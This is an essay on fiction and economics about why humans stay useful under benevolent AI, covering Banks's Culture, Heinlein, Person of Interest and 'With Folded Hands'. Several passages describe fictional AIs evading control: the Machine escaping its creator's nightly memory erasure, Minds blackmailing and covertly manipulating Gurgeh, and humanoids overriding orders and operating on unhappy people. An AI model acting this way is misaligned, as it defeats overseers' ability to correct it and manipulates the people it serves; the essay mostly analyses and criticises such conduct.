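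Economists disagree about whether advanced AI would leave work for humans. In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith is optimistic. He imagines an amount of computing power that produces $1,000 of value in an hour running an AI doctor, or $2,000 running an AI engineer. A human doctor produces only $200 in that hour. It still makes economic sense for the human to see the patient, because the computing power produces more value running the engineer. *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* likewise concludes that this division of labor could keep everyone employed even if AI were better at every job.

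Smith says this is possible but not guaranteed. It depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people, such as a shortage of chips. If energy or land were the limit, the owners of AI could outbid people for it. Horses also had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but once cars arrived, people had better uses for the stables. Smith therefore favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy people need.

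Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, thinks the horses are the better guide to what could happen to human workers. Land that grows food can also hold computers, so a growing population of AIs could make food too expensive for anyone living on wages. Barnett estimated about a one in three chance that wages would fall below subsistence within twenty years, and two in three within a hundred. Comparative advantage doesn't rule this out because, as *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out, it determines who should do which task but not what anyone earns. *Wages under superintelligence* adds that people may no longer be able to afford tools and machines, and would then earn only what they could make with their bare hands.

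*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a less alarming result. In its model, computers can do all valuable work, and the supply of computing power grows without limit. People are still paid because their work saves computing power, but never more than that computing power would cost. In the widget example, the human gets two gadgets a year whether there is one Mind or a billion. Restrepo finds that average wages would be higher than before AI, while labour's share of all income would shrink towards zero. He cites estimates that a brain performs at most about 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and that civilisation's computers might one day perform 10<sup>54</sup>. Ten billion brains would then supply about one part in a hundred trillion trillion of the total computing power.

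Even if Smith is right, comparative advantage doesn't help a novelist much. The AI would do the most valuable work and leave the rest to people, but most plots are about the most valuable work. An AI might leave haircuts to humans because it was busy preventing a war, but it would have no such reason to leave the war to them. Delegating also takes time, because the AI has to explain the job and check the result. The Mind in the example can make a widget in under nine hours, so if delegating would take longer than that, it should make the widget itself.

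People in Banks's Culture can't rely even on dull jobs, because machines too simple to be conscious do them. Banks says a Mind would regard the computer running a factory as a glorified calculator, so a human widget-maker would be competing with that computer rather than with a busy Mind. Upkeep isn't a problem, though, because the Minds are kind and would feed people who made nothing, so any widget a person makes is a small bonus. Barnett also distinguishes wages from welfare, since people without useful work could live on dividends, government payments or charity.

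### Machines without hands

An AI that can't move around or handle tools has a more obvious reason to need people. Mike, the conscious computer in Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, has this limitation. Mannie is the first person to notice that Mike is conscious. *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress by Robert A. Heinlein* (Bernardo, 2022) describes Mannie as a one-armed computer repairman. He introduces Mike to Wyoming Knott, a political agitator, and to an old teacher, Professor Bernardo de la Paz. The four of them plan a revolution, which Mike gives a one in seven chance of success.

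Mike does much of the movement's work by telephone. He invents a leader called Adam Selene, gives him a voice and later a face on video, and runs the whole movement as a man nobody has met. The humans recruit people in person and fight Earth's soldiers in the tunnels. Mannie and the Professor travel to Earth to argue for independence. When bombing cuts Mannie off from Mike near the end, Mannie keeps launching rocks at Earth from a hidden catapult using a much simpler computer.

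Mannie's choices do affect the outcome. At first nobody else knows that Mike is conscious, so if Mannie had reported him to the authorities, there would have been no revolution. But Mike depends on Mannie only because he has to keep this secret and has few friends. Mike controls the payroll, and early in the book he overpays a janitor by about ten quadrillion dollars as a joke. He can also pass for a man on the telephone, so he could hire any number of people, and Mannie would matter less with each one.

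In the television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016), the AI's builder has restricted what it can do. Harold Finch, a programmer, built the Machine for the US government after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It watches everyone through cameras and telephones and predicts violence. The government wants to hear only about terrorism, so Finch has the Machine send him the other cases. It gives him only a social security number, so he and John Reese, who used to work for the CIA, have to find out whether the person it belongs to is about to kill someone or be killed.

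Jonathan Nolan, the creator of *Person of Interest*, says the Machine provides only a number because that is a great starting point for drama. "We're not shy about that," he adds in Smithsonian magazine's *How TV's "Person of Interest" Helps Us Understand the Surveillance Society*. He also explains that, within the story, Finch feared that someone would use the Machine against political rivals, so he made it a black box that takes in everything and gives out almost nothing.

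The nine-digit number Reese receives in *Person of Interest* can distinguish a billion people, which takes about thirty bits, or yes-or-no answers. With one more bit, Reese would know whether he was looking for a victim or a killer. Leaving that bit out protects almost nobody's privacy, but it means Finch and Reese have to investigate before they accuse anybody, whereas a list of future murderers would tempt the police to arrest everyone on it. If people couldn't yet tell whether a powerful AI was trustworthy, they might sensibly restrict it in a similar way, and an aligned AI might sensibly agree. This is the most believable practical reason for an AI to need human agents, but it applies only while people distrust the AI.

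In *Person of Interest*, this reason lasts for about two seasons. Nolan describes the Machine as benevolent in Gizmodo's *What makes the Machine on Person of Interest a science fiction rarity*, which also reports that Finch had been erasing its identity every night to stop it from becoming a person. The Machine gets around this by secretly setting up a company. Each day it prints out its memories, and employees type them back in without knowing what they are. The Machine needs these employees as a group, but any one of them could resign without affecting it. Once the Machine is free, it speaks into the ear of a hacker named Root and tells her where to aim. The writers then introduced a hostile AI, Samaritan, and much of the later plot is a contest between the two machines.

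The AI that narrates Naomi Kritzer's story "Cat Pictures Please" (2015) knows almost everything about people from what they do online. It wants to help them, and it likes pictures of their cats. According to Diabolical Plots' *Hugo Short Story Review*, it works by moving some search results above others so that people see the nudge they need. This has mixed success. One woman can't stop shopping, and the AI is sure it could sort out her problems if she let it run her life for a week. It would book her a therapist, pay her bills with her own money and tidy her closet.

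In *Kindness Constructed in Technology*, King reads the story as showing people who are helpless without machines. But the AI also depends on the woman who shops too much. In return for its help, it asks people only to provide cat pictures and to "actually act in your own interest occasionally". A robot body would let it tidy the closet, but the woman would still have to stop buying clothes. Without a patient's help, an AI can cure a disease more easily than it can change the patient's habits.

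A cleverer AI could get around even this by becoming more persuasive. If it learned exactly which advertisement would make her call a therapist, she would still make the call, but the AI would have made the decision. Kritzer's narrator already nudges people without telling them, as Asimov's Machines do. The people Kritzer's narrator nudges keep control of their lives mainly because it isn't very good at nudging yet.

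### Agents the AI can disown

In *Use of Weapons* (1990), the Culture's secret service, Special Circumstances, employs the soldier Cheradenine Zakalwe. He comes from outside the Culture and fights wars on other people's planets, sometimes for the side his employers want to lose. His contact, Diziet Sma, tracks him down for another job because he once worked with a retired politician who could prevent a war. In return, Zakalwe wants Sma to take him to a woman he has been trying to see for years.

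If Zakalwe's enemies capture him, they have only a foreign mercenary, whereas a captured Culture drone would prove that the Culture was interfering. This is the usual reason for employing someone like him, but it doesn't explain why he has to be human. The Minds could build an android with a false past and no trace of Culture technology. They might have trouble imitating his old friendship with the politician, which makes him hard to replace on this mission, but that doesn't explain why they employed him for so long before it.

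Outside the story, the Culture needs a human agent because Banks invented Zakalwe before he invented the Culture. He told Roberts that the Culture began as a "single-use solution" to a problem with the novel. He had an ultimate warrior and wanted him on the side of the good, so he needed an employer that was basically angelic but willing to use such a man for "dirty but justified work". He told Publishers Weekly that the Culture "grew around that requirement" and that he wrote the first draft in 1974.

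So Banks began with Zakalwe and asked who could decently employ him, rather than beginning with the Minds and asking what they would need a human for. This makes Zakalwe poor evidence about how superintelligences would behave, but it helps explain why he is so much more vivid than Fal, since Banks had worked out what was wrong with him before working out what the Culture was.

We should also be suspicious of a benevolent AI that wants deniable agents, because disowning them lets it avoid answering for what they do. The Culture has statistics to justify interfering, but the people its agent Zakalwe fights never get to check them. There can be decent reasons for secrecy, since a peace that people believe they made themselves may last longer than one imposed from outside. But an aligned AI could often achieve this by openly offering to mediate and letting them make the peace. It would want people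 to know whom to blame if things went wrong, and using a deniable agent like Zakalwe makes that harder.

### Jobs that exist for the worker's sake

The Minds may not need Fal's forecasts at all. Reactor suggests they may consult her to give her something to do, as one might give a dog a chew toy. An AI that understood people would know they like to be useful, and it could easily arrange tasks for them. Yudkowsky doubts this would satisfy anyone, and complains about "cute little roles that any Mind could do better in a flash". Whether people would need more than that depends on what makes a life good.

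Suppose a Mind sends a human to negotiate a ceasefire because the work will make her happy. If she is about to fail, the Mind can secretly save the ceasefire and let her believe that her work made the difference. Or it can let her fail, and thousands of strangers die for the sake of her happiness. A kind AI could accept neither outcome. It could give her work in which failure does little harm, such as organising a festival, but thrillers rarely have such low stakes.

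Banks knew that the Culture's good works could look self-serving. He told Roberts that the Culture at its worst resembles a lady of the manor taking a basket of bread and sweetmeats to the villagers. He thought this was better than nothing, and pointed out that the Culture hadn't made the villagers poor. But hungry villagers care more about getting the bread than about who brings it, so if a machine could bring twice as much, the lady should let it.

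### When only a human will do

Yudkowsky compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe* (1950). Four children help Aslan fight the White Witch, but he raises the army before they arrive and defeats her himself, so Yudkowsky thinks they play no real part. Lewis does give a reason why Aslan needs them. According to a prophecy, the Witch's reign will end when four humans sit on the four thrones at Cair Paravel, and Aslan can't fulfil it himself because he isn't human.

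The prophecy is arbitrary, but people make similar rules for good reasons. One of Yudkowsky's commenters observes that human chess players still hold competitions. Computers have been better at chess for decades, but a player who consults one is cheating, because the point of a tournament is to find out which person plays best. Similarly, even if a superintelligence could predict every vote correctly, it would still have to hold the election, because people want to choose their government, not just get the one they would have chosen.

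According to Banks, any citizen of the Culture, human or machine, can also propose a referendum, and everyone it affects has one vote. When the Culture decided whether to fight the war in *Consider Phlebas*, its ships and habitats voted separately, and those that opposed the war broke away. The Minds couldn't have consented on everyone else's behalf. But with trillions of voters, no single vote decides the outcome, so a novelist who wants a hero needs an event with far fewer participants.

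In *The Player of Games* (1988), Banks invented a reason for an AI to need a human agent. The Empire of Azad chooses its officials, and even its emperor, through an enormously complicated board game, also called Azad. How people play is supposed to reveal what they believe. The Culture sends Jernau Gurgeh, one of its best game-players, to take part. Officially, the Culture leaves other civilisations alone, as the Morning Star notes in its review, but unofficially it has sent him to undermine the empire.

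In Iain M. Banks's *The Player of Games*, a Mind could learn the empire's game, and Gurgeh practises against his ship's Mind on the way there. But the empire treats machines as tools, so losing to one would prove nothing to its rulers, while losing to a man from a society without money, laws or an emperor is humiliating. The Culture could send a human-looking android controlled by a Mind, but that would be a fraud, since the game is supposed to test how a people lives. Gurgeh is therefore a much more convincing agent than Fal or Zakalwe. The Minds need him because of what other people will accept, and becoming cleverer wouldn't change that.

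It is less clear how much Gurgeh decides. He is bored at home but reluctant to take a mission that would keep him away for years. During a match against a talented young player, a bad-tempered drone named Mawhrin-Skel offers to help him cheat so that he can win more perfectly than anyone in the Culture ever has, and he agrees. Mawhrin-Skel then threatens to expose him unless he accepts the mission and asks for the drone to be reinstated in Special Circumstances. According to TV Tropes, Mawhrin-Skel was working for Special Circumstances all along, to make sure that Gurgeh went.

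Gurgeh could still have refused. Banks writes that the Culture's usual penalties are things like not being invited to parties and finding sarcastic articles about oneself on the network. But Gurgeh lives for his reputation, so the threat is serious, and the Minds chose it because they knew him. They keep managing him in Azad. When his play needs more conviction, the drone travelling with him shows him the city's slums and the torture that its rulers watch for entertainment, and he returns to the board angry. The Morning Star finds it ambiguous whether he is playing for love of the game or to prevent suffering, and the Minds have used both motives.

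Yudkowsky's businesswoman had an AI that would have made up any shortfall in her earnings. Similarly, if Gurgeh had stayed at home, the Minds could probably have found another good player, or waited a few years and brought the empire down some other way. If he had gone and lost, they might have had to wait longer. So Gurgeh probably affects when the empire falls and how many people suffer in the meantime, but not whether it falls.

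Gurgeh's moves on the board are his own, and they matter. In the final match he plays the emperor, who believes his own defeat would let the Culture take over. Gurgeh finds a way of playing that expresses the Culture as fully as the emperor's expresses the empire, and for a while he is the only person in the galaxy who could do this job. When the emperor sees that he is going to lose, he tries to kill everyone.

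An aligned AI that needed someone to play for it could have asked Gurgeh honestly. It would have told him what the game was for, what might happen to him and what it would do if he refused. He might well have agreed, since he was bored and had never seen so good a game, and he would then have chosen to go as well as choosing his own moves. Instead, the drone that blackmailed him goes along disguised as his guide, and he never finds out. The drone also narrates the story, but it doesn't identify itself on the first page, where it introduces Gurgeh and then adds, "Me? I'll tell you about me later" (from an extract published by The Bookseller).

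## Why stories about AI-run utopias take place at their borders

In Iain M. Banks's *The Player of Games*, Gurgeh complains that this isn't a heroic age and that "the individual is obsolete". Banks avoids this problem, for Gurgeh and for most of his other heroes, by sending them to places that the Minds don't run. Gurgeh has to leave the galaxy to find an opponent worth playing, on a five-year mission to the Empire of Azad in the Lesser Magellanic Cloud. Settings like this one don't satisfy the redundancy argument's sixth premise, that the superintelligence's reach covers the place where the story happens.

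Banks told io9 in 2008 that nearly all of the Culture's business, from day to day and even from century to century, is "totally, boringly peaceful". He concentrated on the violent parts because they offered the most vivid stories. He told Conyers that tens of trillions of people and machines having a brilliant time would be boring to write and read about. He went further in 2011, telling The Courier that "you can't write an interesting novel about a utopia".

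In Time's *Iain Banks*, another interview from 2008, Lev Grossman reminded Banks that Larry Niven had complained of struggling to think of plots for his Known Space stories, because he had put in so much advanced technology that the people in them had no real problems left. Banks admitted to the same trouble, and pointed out that mobile phones were already causing it on a small scale for writers of ordinary novels. A thriller writer can get around it by sending the hero to a valley with no signal, and Banks did so by setting stories in what he called the "barbarous peripheries", or during a war, when much of the technology isn't working properly.

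Banks's remark to The Courier is probably too strong. He told io9 that he could have written about intense people having anguished relationships on an Orbital, one of the huge ring-shaped habitats where most of the Culture lives, but he thought this sort of campus novel in space would bore him and his existing readers. He blamed his love of big explosions on *Thunderbirds*, the puppet series he watched when he was younger. When he invented some enormous artefact, almost the first thing he considered was how to blow it up. So the Culture novels happen at the edges partly because utopia offers few plots, but also because Banks liked plots with big explosions.

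### Outsiders and doubters

Banks usually sets his stories outside the Culture and tells them through somebody who distrusts it. The hero has something to do because the Minds aren't in charge there, and the distrust makes readers wonder whether the Minds should be in charge anywhere. Banks told io9 that the Culture is basically "completely spiffing, super and brill", but that readers would yawn at books that said only this. A sceptical viewpoint added tension and kept him from preaching.

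Horza, the main character of *Consider Phlebas*, is the most extreme of the doubters. He belongs to a dying species of shapeshifters and works for the Idirans, religious warriors who are fighting the Culture. He doesn't much like them, but he tells Balveda, a Culture agent he has captured, that they are at least on the side of "boring, old-fashioned, biological life", whereas machines rule her people. David Horwich, in an essay on the novels in *Strange Horizons*, points out that Horza has more in common with the Culture than he likes to think. His own species was engineered, and he tries to remove chance from his life just as the Culture does from everyone's. Banks told Roberts that his sympathies were never really in doubt ("La Culture: c'est moi"), but that he had tried hard to make the Culture look like the villains at first.

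If the Minds' help is good, Horza has no good reason to fight them, but he only needs to believe he has one. A doubter can therefore drive a whole novel without making the machines any less benevolent. But Horza has little effect on the war. He fails to capture the Mind he is hunting, the one Fal 'Ngeestra worries about, and its capture would have prolonged the war by seven months at most. According to the novel's appendix, the war lasts 48 years, so his success would have changed its length by about 1%.

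A story can use a distant setting or a convinced opponent of the utopia without using both. *The Player of Games* takes Gurgeh far from the Culture, but although he is bored at home, he has no quarrel with it. *Look to Windward* instead brings a hostile visitor to a Culture habitat.

*Matter* (2008) combines them again. Most of it takes place on a Shellworld, an artificial planet of nested levels, each home to different peoples. The Sarl, who live on one of the inner levels, still have kings. Banks summarises the plot in *In conversation with Andrew J Wilson* (Wilson, 2008). Someone murders the king. One son stays behind, unaware of the danger he is in, while the other, who knows the truth but is "a bit useless", runs away to find their sister. The Culture recruited the sister, Djan Seriy Anaplian, when she was young, and she now works for Special Circumstances. She has grown up in both societies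 and belongs fully to neither, so she can be sceptical about the Culture with some authority.

Banks also used *Matter* to make the Culture seem less omnipotent. When a reader asked in SFX if that was why he had added so many rival civilisations, he said yes. He wanted to show that the Culture has equals, and that beyond them are the Elders, much older civilisations he had first mentioned in *Consider Phlebas*. The Sarl's alien mentors, the Oct, answer to a more advanced species, which answers to one about as powerful as the Culture. However badly the Shellworld's kings behave, the Culture can't take it over without offending an equal.

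Anaplian has room to act because the great powers have agreed to stay out of each other's way. When an ancient war machine wakes under the Shellworld and tries to destroy it, she has one Culture ship to help her instead of a whole civilisation, and she dies stopping the machine. If the Culture and a rival had both sent their best machines, she would have been as much a spectator as Ethan Hunt.

Banks thought people like the Sarl might be better off than the Culture. He told io9 that they know perfectly well how far behind they are, and believe that what counts is how cunningly they use what they have. They still have important things to accomplish, while the Culture and its equals have "nothing more of true substance to win". That would probably mean less to a Sarl foot soldier with an infected wound than to a prince trying to recover his throne.

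### Whether a border would keep an AI out

Machines travel better than people do, which is a problem for stories that use a border setting to keep humans relevant. An AI doesn't need air, food or a cabin, and it doesn't age on a long voyage. According to Banks, each of the Culture's largest ships carries everything the Culture knows and can do anything the Culture can do anywhere. A Culture agent normally travels to the border on a ship with its own Mind, so a superintelligence arrives when she does.

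Distance alone therefore can't explain why a human agent has to do the work. Something also has to keep the machines out while letting the human in. In *Matter* it is another great power, in *The Player of Games* it is the empire's low opinion of machines, and in "The State of the Art" it is Contact's decision to leave Earth alone. The border setting usually depends on one of the other devices, a noninterference code or a need for human agents, and is only as believable as that device.

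War is the exception, since an enemy can jam, damage or destroy machines. But the enemy can kill people at least as easily, and even a damaged superintelligence may be a better strategist than an uninjured human.

A benevolent AI could have good reasons to respect a border, since the people on the other side might not want it there, or crossing might start a war. It would have less reason to keep those people out. The Culture accepts some newcomers, but Banks says it doesn't actively encourage immigration because that looks too much like colonialism in disguise, and because it doesn't want to drain other societies of their best and brightest. It has the space for them. By his figures, the matter in one Earth-sized planet would make 1,500 Orbitals, each with room for perhaps 50 billion people, for a total of 75 trillion, two and a half times the Culture's population.

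It is hard to see how the worry about draining a society of talent applies when everyone could leave, though it is reasonable when a few doctors and engineers want to go. We could expect an aligned AI to leave the Sarl their kingdom if they wanted one, but also to offer any Sarl who was tired of it a place to live. Many might stay, out of loyalty or because their families wouldn't come. Those who stayed would still have a murdered king to avenge, but much of the suffering that makes *Matter* exciting would be gone.

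### Star Trek's Earth and Vinge's invaded anarchists

The border is just as useful to writers whose utopias have no superintelligence. By the twenty-fourth century of *Star Trek*, Earth has got rid of poverty and war, but viewers see very little of life there because the stories follow starship crews into conflicts elsewhere. *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine* (1993–1999) stays at the edge, on a space station next to territory that the hostile Cardassians have only recently given up.

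In "The Maquis, Part II" (1994), the Federation, Earth's alliance of planets, has signed a treaty that puts some of its colonies on the Cardassian side of a new border. The colonists have refused to move, and some have taken up arms as the Maquis. Benjamin Sisko, who commands the station Deep Space Nine, has orders to make them see reason. Doux Reviews' *Star Trek Deep Space Nine Maquis Part II* (2017) quotes his outburst after he receives them. He says that you see paradise from the windows of Starfleet's headquarters, and "it's easy to be a saint in paradise". On the border, he says, the problems haven't all been solved yet, and there are no saints, "just people".

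According to a MetaFilter discussion of the episode, its writer, Ira Steven Behr, considered this line much less optimistic about humanity than anything *Star Trek* had offered before. The line also suggests a second dramatic reason for leaving paradise. A person who has everything can be kind without giving anything up, so an audience learns little from watching him do it. Sisko, by contrast, has to choose between his orders and an old friend who has joined the Maquis, and he lies to an admiral to give the friend more time.

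Keith DeCandido, in Reactor's *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine Rewatch* (2013), thinks the episode complicates the Federation's utopia without tearing it down. He notes that viewers never see the colonists' hardships and only hear a couple of reports of them, one about a machine that makes people sick. The Maquis have blown up a freighter with more than seventy people on board. They could have accepted the Federation's offer to relocate them. Their border exists because they prefer a particular planet to safety, a human preference that technology would not remove.

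When the series does move to Earth, in a two-part story that ends with "Paradise Lost" (1996), the writers bring the dangers of the border there. Somebody has sabotaged the planet's power supply, and soldiers appear in the streets. The restaurant Sisko's father runs in New Orleans, the most convincing piece of paradise in the story, closes for four days. Sisko discovers that an admiral has used the fear of invasion to prepare a coup.

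Vinge's "The Ungoverned" (1985) is set in a part of North America that has no government and relies on private contracts. He told Prometheus that he wanted action but believed a society like this, if it worked, would be "quite sedate" and more peaceful than our own. So he had a neighbouring nation-state invade it, which allowed him to write the action while making it clear that the place had been pleasant before the invasion.

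Vinge can use an invasion instead of sending his hero on a journey only because his anarchists have no superintelligence. If one had been protecting them, the invaders would have come within its reach as soon as they crossed the border, and their tanks would presumably have stopped working, as the weapons of the two fleets over Organia did. A writer whose utopia has a powerful AI therefore has to send the hero outside it.

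### Why the inside is hard to describe

Older writers set their books inside utopia, mostly as guided tours. In Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516), a sailor describes an island he has visited. In William Morris's *News from Nowhere* (1890), a Victorian wakes up in a happy future England, and the people he meets explain it to him. The visitors in B. F. Skinner's *Walden Two* (1948) walk around a model community while its founder answers their questions. A tour can include good arguments, but the visitor has hardly anything to decide except whether to go home, because the founders have already made all the important decisions.

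In "Can Socialists Be Happy?", published at Christmas 1943 under the name John Freeman, George Orwell argued that people can't describe happiness, and perhaps can't imagine it, except by contrast. The Cratchits in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* seem happy because for once they have enough to eat. Medieval songs about spring are cheerful because their singers had spent the winter in smoky huts eating salt pork. When happiness is permanent, the contrast disappears and readers stop believing in it. Orwell thought H. G. Wells's utopias abolished everything we all want to abolish, but left "a hygienic garden suburb infested by naked schoolmarms". He also thought Jonathan Swift wrote superbly about human wickedness in *Gulliver's Travels*, but found the perfectly reasonable horses Swift admired dreary.

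Orwell compared the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness consists in not having toothache. But he was writing in the middle of a war, and he still thought making such wars impossible was a good objective, even if nobody could describe that peace in detail.

In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021), the writer Holden Karnofsky asked several hundred people how much they liked various descriptions of utopias, some from existing books and some his own. None averaged as much as 4 on a five-point scale. He suggests three reasons. Utopias sound dull because they lack conflict. They sound homogeneous because it is hard to describe many people living in different ways, so one way of life seems compulsory. And they sound alien because any world that has changed a lot will be missing things we are fond of. He suspects that a description of our own world would have horrified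 most people a thousand years ago.

The same people were much keener on single improvements. In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky reports that "No one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and an end to discrimination by race or gender all scored at least 4.5. He concludes that utopian writing fails more because of the limits of our imagination than because of any fault in a good future, which seems right. But the popular items all describe the absence of something bad, like the toothache in Orwell's example, so the survey also supports his view that we recognise happiness mainly as relief.

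Banks avoids much of this problem by setting stories at the Culture's border, where conflict keeps them from being dull, and by using foreign heroes, who find the Culture as odd as the reader does and so make it feel less alien. The hardship outside the Culture also makes its comforts more appealing. Anyone who reaches a Culture ship after two hundred pages of mud and torture will enjoy a hot bath as much as the Cratchits enjoyed their goose. Karnofsky counts the Culture and *Star Trek* as probably the most successful utopias of today, and notes that most of the action in both takes place among hostile societies that aren't utopian.

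### Thirty trillion people offstage

Because the stories take place at the Culture's borders, readers see an unrepresentative sample of its citizens. If the ten books named 300 of the Culture's thirty trillion citizens, that would be one in a hundred billion. A sample of 300 picked at random would still usually show what share of citizens were happy, or had ever met a soldier, to within about six percentage points. But Banks didn't pick his characters at random; he looked for people near violent conflict.

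Iain M. Banks writes that Contact is "only a very small part" of the Culture, and no more typical of it than an armed service is of a peaceful country. He doesn't give a number, but suppose one citizen in a million works for Contact or Special Circumstances. A random group of 300 citizens would then have about a one in 3,300 chance of including any of them. Yet Sma, Balveda and Anaplian all work for Special Circumstances, and Gurgeh and Zakalwe do jobs for it. If half of the citizens in the books had some such connection, their share would be 500,000 times higher than in the Culture as a whole.

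The people in Contact aren't typical in temperament either. Most citizens who want danger or power can find it in games or virtual reality. Banks says that some refuse this and leave the Culture altogether, and that Contact, especially Special Circumstances, makes use of a few of them. The Minds therefore select restless people from the population, and Banks selects his characters from among those recruits. Horwich points out that several of them never settle down again. Sma eventually retires to a less advanced planet, and Balveda, after a long sleep in storage, lives only a few months before choosing to die. Most of the Culture's people have never tried anything more dangerous than climbing, so these characters are poor evidence that life there is unbearable.

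The war in *Consider Phlebas* needs the same correction. According to the appendix, just over 850 billion died, but the war was small and short, and rarely touched more than 0.02% of the galaxy by volume. The Culture had eighteen trillion citizens. Even if all the dead had been among them, and a great many were on the other side, the war would have killed about one citizen in a thousand each year for 48 years. That is a terrible death rate for a paradise, but most people in the Culture would have lived much as they had before the war.

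Readers may also get too poor an impression of the Culture's interventions in other civilizations. Quietly preventing a famine gives a novelist little to write about, so the books focus on interventions that need a mercenary. The Minds' statistics also include the quiet cases, which readers don't see.

Most of us make this sort of allowance without thinking when we know the real place. Nobody who watches *Inspector Morse* believes that Oxford's dons murder one another every few weeks. With an invented society, readers have nothing to check the stories against, so they can overestimate how violent it is and, less noticeably, how many of its people matter. Humans in the Culture plots often affect a war or an empire because the plots follow the few who do. For the rest of the thirty trillion, the redundancy argument holds on an ordinary day. Banks writes that they will seldom meet a Contact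 ship in person, and that the ships they know best are cruise liners.

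## Stories in which complete care by machines is a nightmare

Banks sends his heroes to the border of the Culture because life inside it is too pleasant to write about. Other writers keep the hero in a society where machines look after everyone completely, and make that care the disaster. In these stories, the redundancy argument's seventh premise, that the machine's help is good for people, is false, so the hero has a good reason to fight, though not necessarily a chance of winning.

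### "With Folded Hands"

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" appeared in Astounding Science Fiction in 1947. Underhill sells household androids in the small town of Two Rivers. Business is bad, and his own android clears dinner off the table before anyone has eaten it. Walking home one afternoon, he finds a new shop staffed by small black robots called humanoids, who already know his name. They follow a rule they call the Prime Directive: "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". One of them tells him it is time to discuss closing his business.

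The humanoids take over quickly. By the next evening, one of Underhill's salesmen has quit because a humanoid told him he needn't work any more, a customer wants her money back, and the bank has refused Underhill another loan. A humanoid asks him to sign over his property in return for its services. When he says he doesn't intend to give up his business, it tells him, "You have no choice, really." He drives home so upset that he runs a red light, and a humanoid helping the police catches up with him.

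Each of the humanoids' prohibitions follows from the last part of their rule. People who drive may hurt someone, and humanoids drive better, so the humanoids forbid people to drive. Underhill likes mending things around the house, but they take away his tools because he could cut himself. They forbid his wife to cook because kitchen knives are dangerous. Misery is also a harm, so they operate on the brains of people who can't be happy any other way. The rule also tells them to obey, but they would refuse an order to hand over the car keys because obeying it would mean failing to guard the driver.

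The rule gives the humanoids no way to weigh a harm against what a person gains by risking it. American drivers have somewhat more than one fatal accident per hundred million miles, so a ten-mile trip has about a one in eight million chance of killing somebody. Most people would accept that risk to see a friend, but the humanoids would have to refuse it even if it were a thousand times smaller.

In *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, Stoddard reads the story as a reply to Isaac Asimov, whose kindly robots the magazine's readers already knew. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm, and it takes priority over obedience. Taken literally, the part about inaction would require almost everything the humanoids do. Asimov had noticed this problem himself in "Little Lost Robot", which the magazine had printed four months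 earlier. In that story, robots keep dragging scientists away from mild radiation that wouldn't harm them while they work, so the engineers build some robots without that part of the law.

Nobody can do the same for the humanoids. Underhill's lodger, an old man named Sledge, turns out to be their inventor. He built them after his earlier discoveries were used in a war that ruined his planet. He wanted machines that no person could turn into weapons, so he made them impossible for humans to control, and now he can't correct his own mistake. He and Underhill secretly build a device to strike at the humanoids' central brain, 109 light-years away, but it doesn't work.

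Sledge then falls ill, and according to Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands*, the humanoids make him accept their help before he can have the treatment he needs. They tell him that a brain tumour made him believe he was their creator. When Underhill visits him in hospital, Sledge is cheerful and remembers nothing. A humanoid drives Underhill home and notices that he is troubled. Underhill hurriedly assures it that he is perfectly happy, since otherwise he would be next, and sits with his hands folded because he has nothing left to do.

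Underhill's lie also points to a practical flaw in the humanoids' care. They punish unhappiness with surgery, so nobody will admit to being unhappy, and the humanoids can no longer tell whether they are doing any good.

In *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991), Williamson said he wrote the story just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had made people wonder where well-meant inventions might lead. He took his theme, that "the perfect machine would prove to be perfectly destructive", from an abandoned fragment about an astronaut whose robot companion could stand heat, radiation and strong gravity far better than he could.

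Much later, he noticed a more personal source. He had spent his first three years on a remote ranch in the mountains of northern Mexico, in a house with curtains instead of doors. His mother, afraid of scorpions, mountain lions and the bulls that fought outside, kept him too long in a crib his father had built, when he needed to get out and crawl. He thought this had left him with a "deep seated distrust of benevolent protection", made worse because he loved his protectors and couldn't hate them.

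The crib is a fairer example of protective care than the humanoids are, because there were scorpions on the mud floor and a baby can't be expected to avoid them. Williamson's mother was right to use it, but she kept him in it too long. The humanoids protect adults as if they were babies, and never stop.

Campbell accepted the story as it stood but suggested a sequel in which people develop telepathy and similar powers. He was interested in Joseph Rhine, a researcher at Duke University who was looking for evidence of such powers. In the novel that followed, *The Humanoids* (1949), a small band of rebels can do things with their minds that the humanoids can't, which gives people a role again.

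Williamson told McCaffery that Rhine's books halfway persuaded him for a few days. He was also partly convinced that nothing could destroy a perfect machine. He therefore meant the humanoids to learn the new powers and use them to brainwash everyone. The last pages were supposed to show this through the eyes of people who now thought they were happy. The published ending was less clear. He saw reviews in about fifty newspapers, and no two reviewers understood it the same way. Kirkus Reviews considers the novel more hopeful than the original story.

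The rebels' mental powers help them only until the machines acquire the same powers. Banks's Referers lost their importance in the same way, when the Minds learned to forecast as they did.

### "The Machine Stops"

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground, each alone in a small six-sided room. They press buttons for food, music, a bed or a doctor. Vashti gives lectures on the history of music and knows several thousand people, nearly all of them through a screen. Her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the world, asks her to visit him in person, and she goes very reluctantly. He tells her that he climbed to the surface without permission. The Machine's repair equipment dragged him back, and the authorities are threatening to expel him to the surface, where they expect him to die.

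The Machine in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" isn't a superintelligence, and as far as we can tell, it doesn't want anything. Human committees look after it, but no one alive understands the whole of it. When gasping noises spoil the music, Vashti complains, and a committee promises to fix the problem. It doesn't, and people learn to like the noises. They also get used to smelly bathwater and a poetry machine that can't rhyme. Then they find out that the repair equipment needs repair. The beds stop arriving, the light fades and the air turns foul. Vashti's son, Kuno, finds her in the crush, and before they die, he tells her that he has met people living on the surface.

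The people in Forster's story know very little about how to stay alive, but so do most of us. Few people in a modern city could feed themselves for a year if the shops closed. This is tolerable because there are many farms and many people who know how to run them. The danger in the story is that everyone depends on one system that nobody could replace. If such a system had a one in a thousand chance of failing in any year, it would have about an even chance of lasting 700 years.

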